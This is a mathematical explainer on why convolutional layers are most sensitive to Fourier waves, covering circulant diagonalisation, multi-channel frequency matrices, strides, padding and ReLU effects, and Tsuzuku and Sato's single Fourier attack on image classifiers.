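### Three filters on eight pixels

With $N = 8$, the distinct frequencies run from 0 (a flat row) to 4 (pixels that alternate between light and dark). Three simple filters have the following gains:

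| Filter | Gain at frequency $j$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 2, -1)$ | $2 - 2\cos(\pi j/4)$ | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
| $(1, 2, 1)$ | $2 + 2\cos(\pi j/4)$ | 4 | 3.41 | 2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| $(-1, 0, 1)$ | $2\,\lvert\sin(\pi j/4)\rvert$ | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

The first filter subtracts each pixel's neighbours from twice the pixel, so it amplifies fine detail and removes flat brightness. The second is a blur and does the reverse. The third takes the difference between the right and left neighbours. These are equal in both a flat row and an alternating one, so the filter responds most to the frequency in between.

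The candidate patterns are the same for all three filters, and the weights only determine how much each filter amplifies each pattern. So the sensitive directions are waves because the layer is a convolution, and their frequency depends on the weights. We can't yet say whether that frequency will be high, middle or low, because that depends on how training changes the weights.

A filter with only positive weights, such as $(1,2,1)$, is always most sensitive to a uniform change in brightness, which has frequency 0. No filter's gain can exceed $\sum_p |k_p|$, and positive weights reach this limit at frequency 0, where every $\omega^{jp}$ equals 1. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives easily computed bounds on a filter's largest singular value that are exact when all the weights are positive.

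A three-weight filter can't sharply isolate one frequency, though. Its response changes by at most $2\sin(\pi/N)$ times the combined size of the two outer weights from one frequency to the next. For $(-1,2,-1)$ on 32 pixels, the response ranges from 0 to 4 but changes by at most 0.39 per step. Tsuzuku and Sato use this to explain why a layer that is sensitive to one frequency tends to be sensitive to neighbouring ones too. They trained 3 by 3 convolutional layers on 32 by 32 inputs to give the largest possible output for a chosen wave, and did this for four different waves. Each layer also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

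### From eigenvectors to singular vectors

The waves are eigenvectors of the convolution, directions that it only multiplies by a number. That isn't quite enough, because the most stretched direction of a matrix need not be an eigenvector. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged and has no other eigenvector direction, but it stretches some inputs by a factor of 1.62.

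This can't happen with a convolution, because waves of different frequencies are at right angles to one another. Their dot product adds up numbers spaced evenly around a circle, which cancel. Dividing each wave by $\sqrt{N}$ gives it length 1. Let $F$ be the matrix whose columns are these normalised waves, so that $F_{a,j} = \omega^{ja}/\sqrt{N}$. Then $F^*F = I$, where $F^*$ is the conjugate transpose, and

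$$C = F D F^*,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the responses $\hat{k}_0, \dots, \hat{k}_{N-1}$ on its diagonal. Reading from right to left, $F^*$ finds how much of each wave the input contains, $D$ multiplies each amount by the corresponding response, and $F$ adds the waves back together. The matrix $C$ is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place with wrap-around. The formula is the standard diagonalisation of such matrices.

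The claim about sensitivity now takes one line. Write the input as $x = \sum_j c_j f_j$, where $f_j$ is column $j$ of $F$. Because the columns are at right angles and have length 1,

$$\|x\|_2^2 = \sum_j |c_j|^2, \qquad \|Cx\|_2^2 = \sum_j |\hat{k}_j|^2\, |c_j|^2.$$

For an input of fixed norm, the output has the largest norm when the input contains only the frequency with the largest gain. So the gains are the singular values of the convolution, and the waves are right singular vectors.

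Other directions can be as sensitive as waves. If two frequencies have the same gain, any mixture of their waves is equally sensitive. In the extreme case, the filter $(0,1,0)$ copies its input, so every frequency has a gain of 1 and all directions are equally sensitive.

### Sine, cosine and the position of the stripes

Real images need real waves, which combine the complex waves at $j$ and $-j$. If the weights are real, the responses at these two frequencies are complex conjugates. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle of $\hat{k}_j$. Multiplying each complex wave by its own response then gives

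$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi ja}{N} + \varphi\right) \;\longrightarrow\; |\hat{k}_j| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi ja}{N} + \varphi + \theta_j\right).$$

Convolution preserves a real wave's frequency, scales the wave by the gain, and may shift it. For example, the filter $(-1,0,1)$ shifts a wave by a quarter of a cycle, which turns a cosine into a multiple of a sine. The output isn't a multiple of the input, so the cosine is not an eigenvector, but it is still a right singular vector.

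The phase $\varphi$ doesn't affect the gain. Sine and cosine waves differ only in phase, so the layer is equally sensitive to both, and moving the stripes across the image doesn't weaken their effect. Tsuzuku and Sato multiply their two complex waves by $1+\sqrt{-1}$ and $1-\sqrt{-1}$, which gives a cosine shifted by an eighth of a cycle. By this argument, any other phase would disturb a single layer just as much. Shifting *any* pattern by whole pixels leaves the length of the layer's output unchanged, because shifting before the convolution gives the same result as shifting after it, and a shift doesn't change length.

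*What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) gives a small example of these pairs. The first row of its 6 by 6 matrix is $(1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6)$, and the singular values are 63, 28, 28, 1, 0 and 0. The value 63 belongs to the flat vector and the value 1 to the alternating one. The two 28s belong to the sine and cosine with one cycle, and the two zeros to the sine and cosine with two cycles.

Because of this symmetry, a program needs only about half of the responses. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) builds layers directly from their frequency responses and stores $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1$ of them for an input of length $d$, which is five for eight pixels.

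### Two dimensions

On an $N$ by $N$ image, the wave of frequency $(i,j)$ is $w_{a,b} = \omega^{ia+jb}$. Moving it by $p$ rows and $q$ columns multiplies it by $\omega^{ip+jq}$, so the response of a kernel $K$ is

$$\hat{K}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q} K_{p,q}\, \omega^{ip+jq}.$$

The matrix of the convolution now has $N^2$ rows and columns. Flattening the image row by row makes it an $N$ by $N$ grid of blocks. Each block is circulant and links one row of the output to one row of the input. The block depends only on the offset between the two rows, so the blocks also follow a circulant pattern, and the matrix is called doubly block circulant. The matrix of its normalised waves is $Q = F \otimes F$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The diagonalisation $QDQ^*$ then works as before.

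Take the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Sobel filter applies $(1,2,1)$ down the columns and $(-1,0,1)$ along the rows, so its gain is the product of the two one-dimensional gains. The maximum gain is $4 \times 2 = 8$, at frequency $(0, N/4)$. The filter is therefore most sensitive to vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, which is 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image or 56 across a 224-pixel one. If the filter is rotated by 90 degrees, it is most sensitive to horizontal stripes instead.

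The published definitions of $Q$ differ in their normalisation. Sedghi and colleagues leave the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ out of $F$ and define $Q = \frac{1}{N} F \otimes F$, which is equivalent to the $Q$ above. Tsuzuku and Sato include the factor in $F$ and then divide by $N$ again, so the columns of their $Q$ have length $1/N$ instead of 1. Taken literally, this would make the responses in their decomposition $N^2$ times too large, a factor of 1,024 for CIFAR-10. This notational slip doesn't affect the argument, and the table of symbols in the appendix of *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* omits the extra division. But the pseudocode for the single Fourier attack also uses the normalised $F$, which gives a wave of amplitude $2\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon/N$. On a 224-pixel image, that is 1.3% of $\varepsilon$, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to rescale the wave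 to the intended maximum norm.

### Several channels: one small matrix per frequency

A layer with $m_{\text{in}}$ input and $m_{\text{out}}$ output channels has a separate kernel for every pair of channels. Feed it a wave of frequency $(i,j)$ whose strength in input channel $d$ is $y_d$. Each kernel multiplies the wave by its own response, and output channel $c$ adds up the results:

$$\sum_d \hat{K}_{i,j,c,d}\; y_d\, w = \left(P^{(i,j)} y\right)_c w.$$

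The layer keeps the wave's frequency in every channel and changes the vector of strengths $y$ to $P^{(i,j)}y$. The frequency response is now an $m_{\text{out}}$ by $m_{\text{in}}$ matrix $P^{(i,j)}$ instead of a single number. For a layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels, this matrix is 64 by 3.

Different frequencies still don't mix, so one can find the singular vectors of each small matrix separately. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the singular values of the whole layer are exactly the singular values of all $N^2$ small matrices put together. Proposition 1 of Tsuzuku and Sato writes the same structure as

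$$M = (I_{m_{\text{out}}} \otimes Q)\, L\, (I_{m_{\text{in}}} \otimes Q)^*,$$

where $M$ is the matrix of the layer and $I_m$ is the $m$ by $m$ identity matrix. $L$ consists of one diagonal block for each pair of channels, and the entries of these blocks at one frequency make up $P^{(i,j)}$. The right singular vectors of the layer have the form $y \otimes w$, where $w$ is a single wave and $y$ is a right singular vector of the small matrix for that wave's frequency. For a colour image, $y$ is the colour of the stripes. Its entries can be complex, in which case the red, green and blue stripes sit at slightly different positions.

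A one-dimensional example with two input channels, A and B, shows how much the mix can matter. Let the first output apply $(-1,2,-1)$ to A and subtract the same filter's output for B. Let the second output apply $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$ to both channels and add the results. With $h = 2 - 2\cos(\pi j/4)$ and $g = 1 + \cos(\pi j/4)$, the small matrix is

$$P^{(j)} = \begin{pmatrix} h & -h \\ g & g \end{pmatrix}.$$

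Its right singular vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the same wave in both channels, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is opposite waves. On eight pixels, the gains are:

| Channel mix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wave in both, $\sqrt{2}\,g$ | 2.83 | 2.41 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Opposite waves, $\sqrt{2}\,h$ | 0 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 4.83 | 5.66 |

The layer is most sensitive to a pattern of alternating pixels with opposite signs in the two channels, but its output is zero when both channels have the same pattern.

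Tsuzuku and Sato add the same wave to the red, green and blue channels, so their heat maps show only how sensitive a network is to grey waves. For the layer in this example, they would find frequency 0 the most sensitive and frequency 4 completely harmless. A dark spot on such a map could therefore mean that a frequency is harmless in every mix of colours, or only that it is harmless in grey.

### Computing all the singular values

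The theorem leads to a short algorithm:

1. Pad each kernel with zeros to the size of the image and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. For each frequency, collect the responses for all pairs of channels into the small matrix $P^{(i,j)}$.
3. Compute the singular values of every small matrix and pool them.

Sedghi and colleagues do this in two lines of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. With $m$ channels in and out, their algorithm takes on the order of $N^2 m^2 (m + \log N)$ operations, compared with $N^6 m^3$ for decomposing the full matrix. For 64 channels on a 32 by 32 feature map (the grid of values that a layer outputs), the full matrix has 65,536 rows and columns. The algorithm replaces it with 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64, which takes roughly a million times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. If the weights are real, only the matrices for the 514 distinct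 frequencies are needed.

Sedghi and colleagues ran the algorithm on a pretrained ResNet and found that the first layer had much larger singular values than the rest. They also used it during training to cap each layer's singular values, then transformed the result back and cut the kernel down to its original size. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 whose layers had largest singular values between 2.5 and 2.8, a cap of 0.5 reduced the test error from 6.2% to 5.3%.

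The main practical difficulty is storing the padded kernels, which take up $N^2 m^2$ numbers. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) reduces this by splitting a layer into three convolutions. The first and last have 1 by 1 kernels and only mix channels, and the middle one has the full-size kernel but only $r$ channels. If the outer two are orthogonal (so that they preserve lengths within those $r$ channels), the middle one has all the layer's nonzero singular values. Halving the number of channels this way needs a quarter of the memory and is up to eight times faster in theory, but the layer can no longer represent every kernel. The paper also extends the exact formula to strides above 1.

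van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, drop the fast Fourier transform altogether. Their method comes from local Fourier analysis, a technique for studying solvers of differential equations. It evaluates the sum for $P^{(i,j)}$ directly at each frequency, which takes only nine terms per entry for a 3 by 3 kernel. This removes the $\log N$ and leaves a cost on the order of $N^2 m^3$. With 16 channels, the new method was 1.09 times as fast as the Fourier transform method on 256 by 256 inputs and 1.44 times as fast on 16,384 by 16,384 inputs. Nearly nine tenths of the saving at the larger size came from the singular value step, which ran faster because the new code left the matrices in a more convenient order in memory. For the image sizes that classifiers normally use, the choice between the two methods makes little difference, while the choice between either of them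 and the full matrix makes an enormous one. The full matrix for a 32 by 32 input took van Betteray and colleagues over 400 seconds to decompose, and both fast methods found 64 times as many singular values in under three seconds.

Newer work on robustness still relies on the same calculation. For example, *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the frequency responses to estimate the most that a convolutional layer can stretch its input.

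### How much more sensitive than to noise?

A layer stretches no direction more than its best wave, but it might not stretch that wave much more than random noise. Noise with independent pixel values spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a layer stretches it by roughly the root-mean-square of the gains. For a single-channel filter, this equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The filters $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(1,2,1)$ stretch noise by about 2.45 and their best wave by 4, which is 1.6 times as much. The filter $(-1,0,1)$ stretches noise by about 1.41 and its best wave by 2, which is 1.4 times as much.

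Small kernels limit this ratio. The gain is at most the sum of the sizes of the weights, so for $k$ by $k$ kernels on $m_{\text{in}}$ channels, the best wave has at most $k\sqrt{m_{\text{in}}}$ times the effect of noise. For a 3 by 3 layer on a colour image, the limit is 5.2. In the linear model of a whole classifier, the best perturbation had an advantage of 388 on a 224 by 224 image. A single convolution can therefore supply only a small part of such an advantage. The rest would have to come from later layers, whose gains multiply if they amplify the same frequencies.

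## How much of the result survives in a whole network?

A classifier has many convolutions, with skip connections, normalisation, subsampling and activation functions between them, and it outputs a label instead of a feature map. Propositions 2 to 5 of Tsuzuku and Sato extend the single-layer result to the linear parts of such a network. They assume circular padding and leave out activation functions and max pooling.

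### Stacked layers

Proposition 2 is about stride-1 convolutions with nothing between them. Each layer keeps a wave's frequency and multiplies its vector of channel strengths by a small matrix, so $d$ layers multiply it by

$$P^{(i,j)}_d \cdots P^{(i,j)}_2\, P^{(i,j)}_1.$$

The proof writes every layer as $(I \otimes Q)\,L\,(I \otimes Q)^*$. Each layer's $Q^*$ cancels the $Q$ of the layer before it, which leaves a product of the $L$ matrices in the middle. So the stack, like a single layer, has one small matrix per frequency, and its right singular vectors are single waves in some mix of channels.

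With one channel, the layers' gains multiply. On eight pixels, the filter $(-1,0,1)$ has a gain of 2 at frequency 2 and 1.41 at frequency 1. Ten layers of this filter have gains of 1,024 and 32, so the ratio between the two gains grows from 1.41 to 32.

This sharpening is much slower on larger images, where neighbouring frequencies have almost the same gain. On a 32 by 32 image, one layer of the Sobel filter amplifies the wave with the highest gain 2.3 times as much as random noise, and ten layers amplify it 6.7 times as much. A more selective stack of layers could in principle raise this ratio further. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the limit on this ratio is $\sqrt{n/2}$ for any wave that needs a partner frequency, which is 39 for a CIFAR-10 image and 274 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

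With several channels, the gain of a stack can be smaller than the product of its layers' largest gains. The two-channel layer from the last section applies $(-1,2,-1)$ to the difference between its inputs and a blur to their sum. Its largest gain is 5.66, for alternating pixels with opposite signs in the two channels. But the output is entirely in the first channel, and the layer is less sensitive to a wave in one channel than to opposite waves in both. Two stacked copies of the layer therefore have a largest gain of 22.6, not $5.66^2 = 32$. If the second layer ignored the first channel, the wave would disappear.

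### Skip connections and normalisation

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so a linear block $M$ becomes $M + I$. Copying an image is also a convolution, with the filter $(0,1,0)$, and the sum of two convolutions is a convolution, which proves Proposition 3. The small matrix at each frequency changes from $P$ to $P + I$.

Waves are still singular vectors after adding a skip connection, but the ranking of the frequencies can reverse. The filter $(0.25, -0.5, 0.25)$ has a gain of 1 for alternating pixels and 0 for a flat row. A skip connection turns it into the blur $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$, which has a gain of 0 for alternating pixels and 1 for a flat row. More often, the skip connection makes the gains more even, because it passes every frequency equally. Ten layers of $(-1,0,1)$ with a skip connection around each one amplify frequency 2 12.9 times as much as frequency 1, compared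 with 32 times as much without the skip connections.

Proposition 4 covers normalisation layers such as batch normalisation. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The constants it adds or subtracts are the same with and without a perturbation, so only the scaling affects sensitivity. The scaling multiplies each row of $P$ by a number, which gives the matrix of another convolution.

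Such scaling can change which frequency a layer amplifies most only if the layer has several channels. For example, if normalisation shrinks the first output of the two-channel layer to a tenth of its size, the gain for alternating pixels drops from 5.66 to 0.57. The largest gain is then 2.83, for a flat pattern, so the frequency the layer amplifies most moves from the highest possible to zero.

The restriction to test time matters because batch normalisation takes its statistics from the current batch during training. The proposition also wouldn't apply to a layer that computes its mean and standard deviation from each image separately, since a perturbation could then change the scaling.

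### Strides merge frequencies

The sampling in a strided convolution can change a wave's frequency. The alternating row $1, -1, 1, -1, \dots$ becomes $1, 1, 1, \dots$ if one keeps every second pixel. In general, keeping every $s$-th pixel of a wave gives

$$\omega_N^{\,j(sa)} = \omega_{N/s}^{\,ja}, \qquad \omega_N = \exp(2\pi\sqrt{-1}/N),$$

which depends only on the remainder of $j$ after division by $N/s$. Frequencies that differ by a multiple of $N/s$ become identical. This merging is called aliasing.

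Each output frequency therefore collects contributions from $s$ input frequencies on a row of pixels, or $s^2$ on an image. Proposition 5 states that every right singular vector of the layer can be a combination of waves from one such group, provided that $N$ is divisible by $s$. With $(-1,2,-1)$ on eight pixels and a stride of 2, the groups are pairs:

| Input frequencies | Gains before sampling | Output frequency | Singular value |
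|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.59 and 3.41 | 1 | 2.45 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 3.41 and 0.59 | 3 | 2.45 |

The singular value is $\sqrt{(g_1^2 + g_2^2)/2}$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gains. The division by 2 comes from discarding half of the output values. (The appendix of *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* uses waves that don't have length 1 in this step and so omits the factor, which is the same for every group.)

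The layer here is still most sensitive to a pure wave, because the flat row in that wave's group has a gain of zero. For frequencies 1 and 5, the best pattern is a mixture of the two waves, with the weaker about a sixth as strong as the stronger. A real-valued version also needs the partner frequencies 7 and 3, so it's a three-cycle wave with a faint one-cycle wave added.

Sampling can also make a layer's sensitivity depend on where a wave's stripes fall, as frequencies 2 and 6 show. The layer stretches the row $1, 0, -1, 0, \dots$ by a factor of 2, but if the stripes move by one pixel, to $0, 1, 0, -1, \dots$, every output that the layer keeps is zero. A stride-1 layer is equally sensitive to a wave wherever its stripes fall, but with a larger stride this is guaranteed only for shifts by a multiple of the stride.

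Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights followed by sampling, so Proposition 5 covers it. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes an alternating wave before sampling can turn it into uniform brightness.

Tsuzuku and Sato describe the sensitive directions of convolutional networks as combinations of a few Fourier basis functions. One layer with a stride of 2 combines waves in groups of four, and the groups grow with each additional strided layer. A network that shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 feature map has a total stride of 32, so each output frequency receives contributions from 1,024 waves. For a total stride of $s$, the best single wave in a group achieves at least $1/s$ of the group's largest stretch. That guarantees half for a stride of 2 but only 1/32 for a stride of 32. These are worst-case figures, and the alternating wave in the table achieves its group's largest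 stretch.

### Zero padding

With zero padding, the layer treats pixels at the edges of the image differently from those in the middle, so the exact result fails. For the earlier example of $(-1,2,-1)$ on eight pixels, at stride 1, the largest singular value falls from 4 to 3.88, and the most stretched pattern is now an alternating row that fades towards both ends. The pure alternating wave is no longer a singular vector, but the layer still stretches it by a factor of 3.77, which is 97% of the maximum. On 32 pixels, that percentage rises to almost 99%.

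Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, compared the singular values of zero-padded and circular layers more generally. He proved that the average difference shrinks at least in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width of the input. For trained layers applied to 10 by 10 inputs, he compared the sums of all the singular values, and the circular calculation gave these overestimates:

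| Filter size | Networks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | VGG16, VGG19, ResNets | 5.6–7.9% |
| 5 by 5 | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, Inception networks | 9.4–13.5% |
| 7 by 7 | DenseNet201, GoogLeNet, ResNets | 11.8–14.1% |
| 11 by 11 | AlexNet | 22.5% |

A 10 by 10 input is very small, narrower than the AlexNet filter. In Yi's tests with random filters, doubling the input width from 10 to 20 cut the approximation's average error in the largest singular value from 16.1% to 4.3% for 5 by 5 filters, and from 31.4% to 8.4% for 7 by 7 filters. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) likewise reports that the error grows with kernel size and shrinks with input size.

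Zero padding also can't raise a layer's maximum sensitivity much above the value from the circular calculation. Yi proved that a zero-padded layer stretches no input by more than the largest gain over all frequencies, including fractional ones that don't fit the image exactly. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, turn this into a bound that needs only the whole-number frequencies. They multiply an upper estimate for the circular layer by a correction factor. For a 3 by 3 kernel and three rounds of their algorithm, this factor is about 1.04 on a 32-pixel input and 1.005 on a 224-pixel one.

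These results concern the singular values, but the Fourier argument is about the singular vectors, which can differ even when the values are similar. A small disturbance can thoroughly mix directions whose gains are almost equal. This is only a limited problem, because a mixture of waves with nearly equal gains is barely more effective than any one of them.

Some exact properties disappear under zero padding. A filter that moves the image by one pixel preserves the length of every input under circular padding, but under zero padding it pushes a row or column of pixels off the edge, which can reduce the length. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) studies layers whose matrices are orthogonal, so that their nonzero singular values are all 1. Such layers exist for almost all practical architectures with circular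 padding, but zero padding restricts them.

Edge effects also spread with depth. After one 3 by 3 layer, they cover a border one pixel wide, which is 12% of a 32 by 32 image and 1.8% of a 224 by 224 one. After ten stride-1 layers, they cover 86% of the smaller image and 17% of the larger one. Yi shows that, for a fixed number of layers, as the image grows, the product of the zero-padded matrices approaches the prediction from the product of the frequency responses. Proposition 2 is therefore a good approximation for the early layers of an ImageNet network but much less reliable for the late ones, where 24 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 feature map are on the border.

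### A disturbed feature map needn't change the label

The propositions are about how far a perturbation moves a network's hidden features. But the predicted label depends on the logits, the scores that the last layer gives to each class, and a large change in the features can leave the logits unchanged.

Suppose the final layer is dense, with a separate weight for every feature at every position. A logit is then $v^\top M x$, where $M$ is the matrix of the convolutions and $v$ holds the class's weights. The logit is most sensitive to the direction $M^\top v$. If every frequency has a nonzero gain (or, with several channels, every input direction does), $M^\top v$ can be any vector, depending on $v$.

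Take the two-pixel layer from the first section, which stretches the flat image most. With final weights of 2 and −1, the logit is

$$2(2x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 + 2x_2) = 3x_1,$$

which depends on the first pixel alone. So the convolutions in a network with a dense final layer don't force its logits to be sensitive to waves. They do make it more likely. If $v$ is random, the strength of each wave in $M^\top v$ is on average proportional to that wave's gain, so a wave that the convolutions amplify also tends to have a large effect on the logit. Training can strengthen this tendency or remove it.

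Many networks, including ResNets, use global average pooling instead, which averages each channel over all positions before the final layer. This average keeps only the frequency-zero component. In a purely linear network with stride 1 and circular padding, a wave of any other frequency keeps that frequency through every layer, so its average at the end is zero. Ten layers of $(-1,0,1)$ may amplify such a wave a thousandfold without changing any logit. The network's output depends only on the average red, green and blue values of the photograph.

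Taken literally, the linear theory predicts a fool ratio of zero for every wave except a uniform change in brightness or colour. Strides add some exceptions, because they merge other frequencies with frequency zero. With a total stride of 32 on a 224-pixel image, the exceptions are waves whose number of cycles is a multiple of 7 in both directions, or 2% of all frequencies. The heat map of such a network would be a regular grid of isolated points. Zero padding lets slightly more through at the edges.

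### Activation functions can carry a wave to the label

The propositions no longer hold when a network has activation functions, because these mix frequencies. Activation functions can also move part of a wave to frequency zero. The following calculation uses only the definition of ReLU, but it isn't in Tsuzuku and Sato's paper.

Suppose that a convolution outputs a wave of amplitude $a$ around zero. ReLU keeps the crests and sets the troughs to zero, so the mean over a cycle is no longer zero:

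$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} a\cos\theta \, d\theta = \frac{a}{\pi}.$$

The full output is

$$\max(0, a\cos\theta) = \frac{a}{\pi} + \frac{a}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2a}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \frac{2a}{15\pi}\cos 4\theta + \cdots$$

ReLU halves the amplitude $a$ of the original wave and adds a constant and waves at even multiples of its frequency. On a grid of pixels, the mean is exactly $a/\pi$ only after averaging over all positions of the stripes. For example, pixels that alternate between $a$ and $-a$ have a mean of $a/2$ after ReLU.

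In *DC is all you need* (2024), Kechris, Dan and colleagues derive the constant and the higher frequencies from a Taylor expansion of ReLU. They find that the constant helps a network extract features related to the frequencies in its input.

Global average pooling passes this constant to the final layer. If the input wave has amplitude $\varepsilon$, the convolution has gain $g$ and the final layer gives the channel a weight $u$ for some class, then the wave changes that class's logit by $u g \varepsilon/\pi$. Subtracting the wave has the same effect as adding it, because reversing its sign only shifts the stripes by half a cycle. That would explain the symmetric responses that Jetley and colleagues found.

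*Alias-Free Convnets* points out that ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies, and that those above the grid's limit alias to lower ones. On a 32-pixel grid, doubling the frequency of a 12-cycle wave would give 24 cycles, which look the same as 8. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) adds that a low-pass filter after the activation function can't simply remove these aliased components. The amount of mixing depends on the activation function. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthesizing InSAR Patches* (2020), a paper on synthetic radar images, found that ReLU spreads the spectrum more broadly than the smoother sigmoid and tanh.

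### A wave on top of a photograph

Hidden features aren't zero before the wave arrives. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) points out that an activation function adds high frequencies only if its inputs span the nonlinear part. For ReLU, this means that they have to cross zero. If the photograph alone gives a value $b$ that is larger than $a$, ReLU passes the wave unchanged, and the mean doesn't move. If $b$ is below $-a$, ReLU removes the wave completely. In between, the mean rises by

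$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(b \arccos\left(-\frac{b}{a}\right) + \sqrt{a^2 - b^2}\right) - \max(0,b),$$

which is $0.32a$ at $b = 0$ and $0.11a$ at $b = \pm a/2$.

Now let $b$ vary across the image, with a probability density of $p$ near zero. Averaging the formula over $b$, a faint wave of amplitude $a$ raises the mean by about $pa^2/4$. If $b$ has a standard normal distribution, $p$ is 0.40 and the rise is about $0.1a^2$. The rise grows with the square of the amplitude, so a wave of amplitude 0.2 raises the mean by 0.004 and one of amplitude 0.4 raises it by 0.016.

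The same calculation shows that any small perturbation raises the mean after ReLU by an amount that depends on the average squared disturbance at the ReLU's input. The convolution's gain therefore matters more, because its effect is squared. This also directly links the singular values to the label. For an input of fixed Euclidean norm, the rise is largest when the input is the wave to which the layer is most sensitive. The filter $(-1,2,-1)$ amplifies this wave 1.6 times as much as noise, so the wave raises the mean after ReLU 2.7 times as much. For the stack of ten Sobel layers followed by a single ReLU, the factor would be about 45.

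The wave also has an effect proportional to $a$. ReLU passes the wave where features are positive and blocks it where they are negative, which multiplies the wave by an on-off pattern that depends on the photograph. The product has a nonzero mean if the pattern contains the wave's frequency. For faint waves, this effect can be larger on a single image than the rise proportional to $a^2$, but its sign depends on how the stripes line up with the photograph's content, so it pushes different images in different directions. The $a^2$ rise is never negative, so it pushes every image in the same direction, which a universal perturbation requires.

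### Deeper networks

A similar argument works at any depth if the network has stride 1, circular padding and global average pooling. Shifting the image then leaves every logit unchanged, whatever the activation functions are. Suppose also that a photograph is equally likely to appear in any shifted position. The average change in a logit can't depend on where a perturbation $\delta$ sits, so for small $\delta$ it has the form

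$$c\,\bar{\delta} + \delta^\top C\, \delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean of $\delta$, $c$ is a constant and $C$ is a symmetric matrix that commutes with shifts. (This is for one input channel. With three, the first term has a separate constant for each colour.) For any wave except a flat one, the first term is zero. The eigenvectors of $C$ are waves, because it commutes with shifts. So among small perturbations with zero mean and a fixed Euclidean norm, none raises the average logit more than the best wave does.

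This argument recovers much of Tsuzuku and Sato's conclusion without assuming that the network is linear. However, it describes the average change in a logit, whereas a fool ratio is the fraction of images whose predicted label changes. The strides and zero padding in real networks also break the symmetry, and a perturbation of 10/255 may be too large for the approximation to hold once several layers have amplified it.

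Max pooling provides another route. On a uniform part of an image, the larger of two neighbouring values is their average plus half the difference between them. For a wave of amplitude $a$ and frequency $j$, this raises the mean by

$$\frac{2a}{\pi}\sin\left(\frac{\pi j}{N}\right),$$

averaged over all positions of the stripes. Unlike the rise from ReLU, this doesn't require the features to be near zero, and it is proportional to $a$ instead of $a^2$. It is largest for fine stripes. In a strongly textured region, however, the same pixel stays the largest with or without the wave, and the wave adds to it or subtracts from it depending on where the pixel is.

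### What the linear theory predicts

The propositions predict that, at a fixed Euclidean norm, a well-chosen wave should disturb hidden features more than random noise or a change to one pixel does. A single-pixel change contains every frequency equally, so a layer stretches it about as much as noise. Small kernels should make neighbouring frequencies similarly harmful. A fully connected network has no shared weights, so nothing in its architecture should make it especially sensitive to waves.

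The theory doesn't predict which frequency is the most harmful, which class the network will output, or how many labels will change. It also doesn't predict that labels will change in a network with global average pooling, unless aliasing, edge effects or nonlinear layers shift the wave to frequency zero. High fool ratios would therefore fit the theory without showing that the network behaves linearly. Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a wave is a more direct test. In a linear network, adding and subtracting the wave change each logit by equal and opposite amounts, whereas the change produced by ReLU has the same sign in both cases.

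## Do trained networks fail along Fourier directions more than along others?

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the linear theory's predictions in 2018 on networks trained on six datasets. On most of them, Fourier waves caused far more errors than noise did. The comparisons with single pixels and with fully connected networks also support the theory, but their controls are weaker.

### Measuring one frequency at a time

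The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every colour channel of every image. The wave is real-valued, combining a chosen frequency $(i,j)$ with its mirror frequency $(N-i,N-j)$, and is scaled to a maximum norm of $\varepsilon$. The fool ratio for that frequency is the fraction of images whose predicted label changes. To draw a heat map, Tsuzuku and Sato measure the fool ratio at every frequency, using a new random batch of images each time.

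The measurement needs only the network's predicted labels, not its weights or scores. Two whole numbers specify each frequency, and a 224 by 224 image has only 25,090 distinct frequencies, so one can try them all. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, would need fewer queries because neighbouring frequencies tend to have similar fool ratios.

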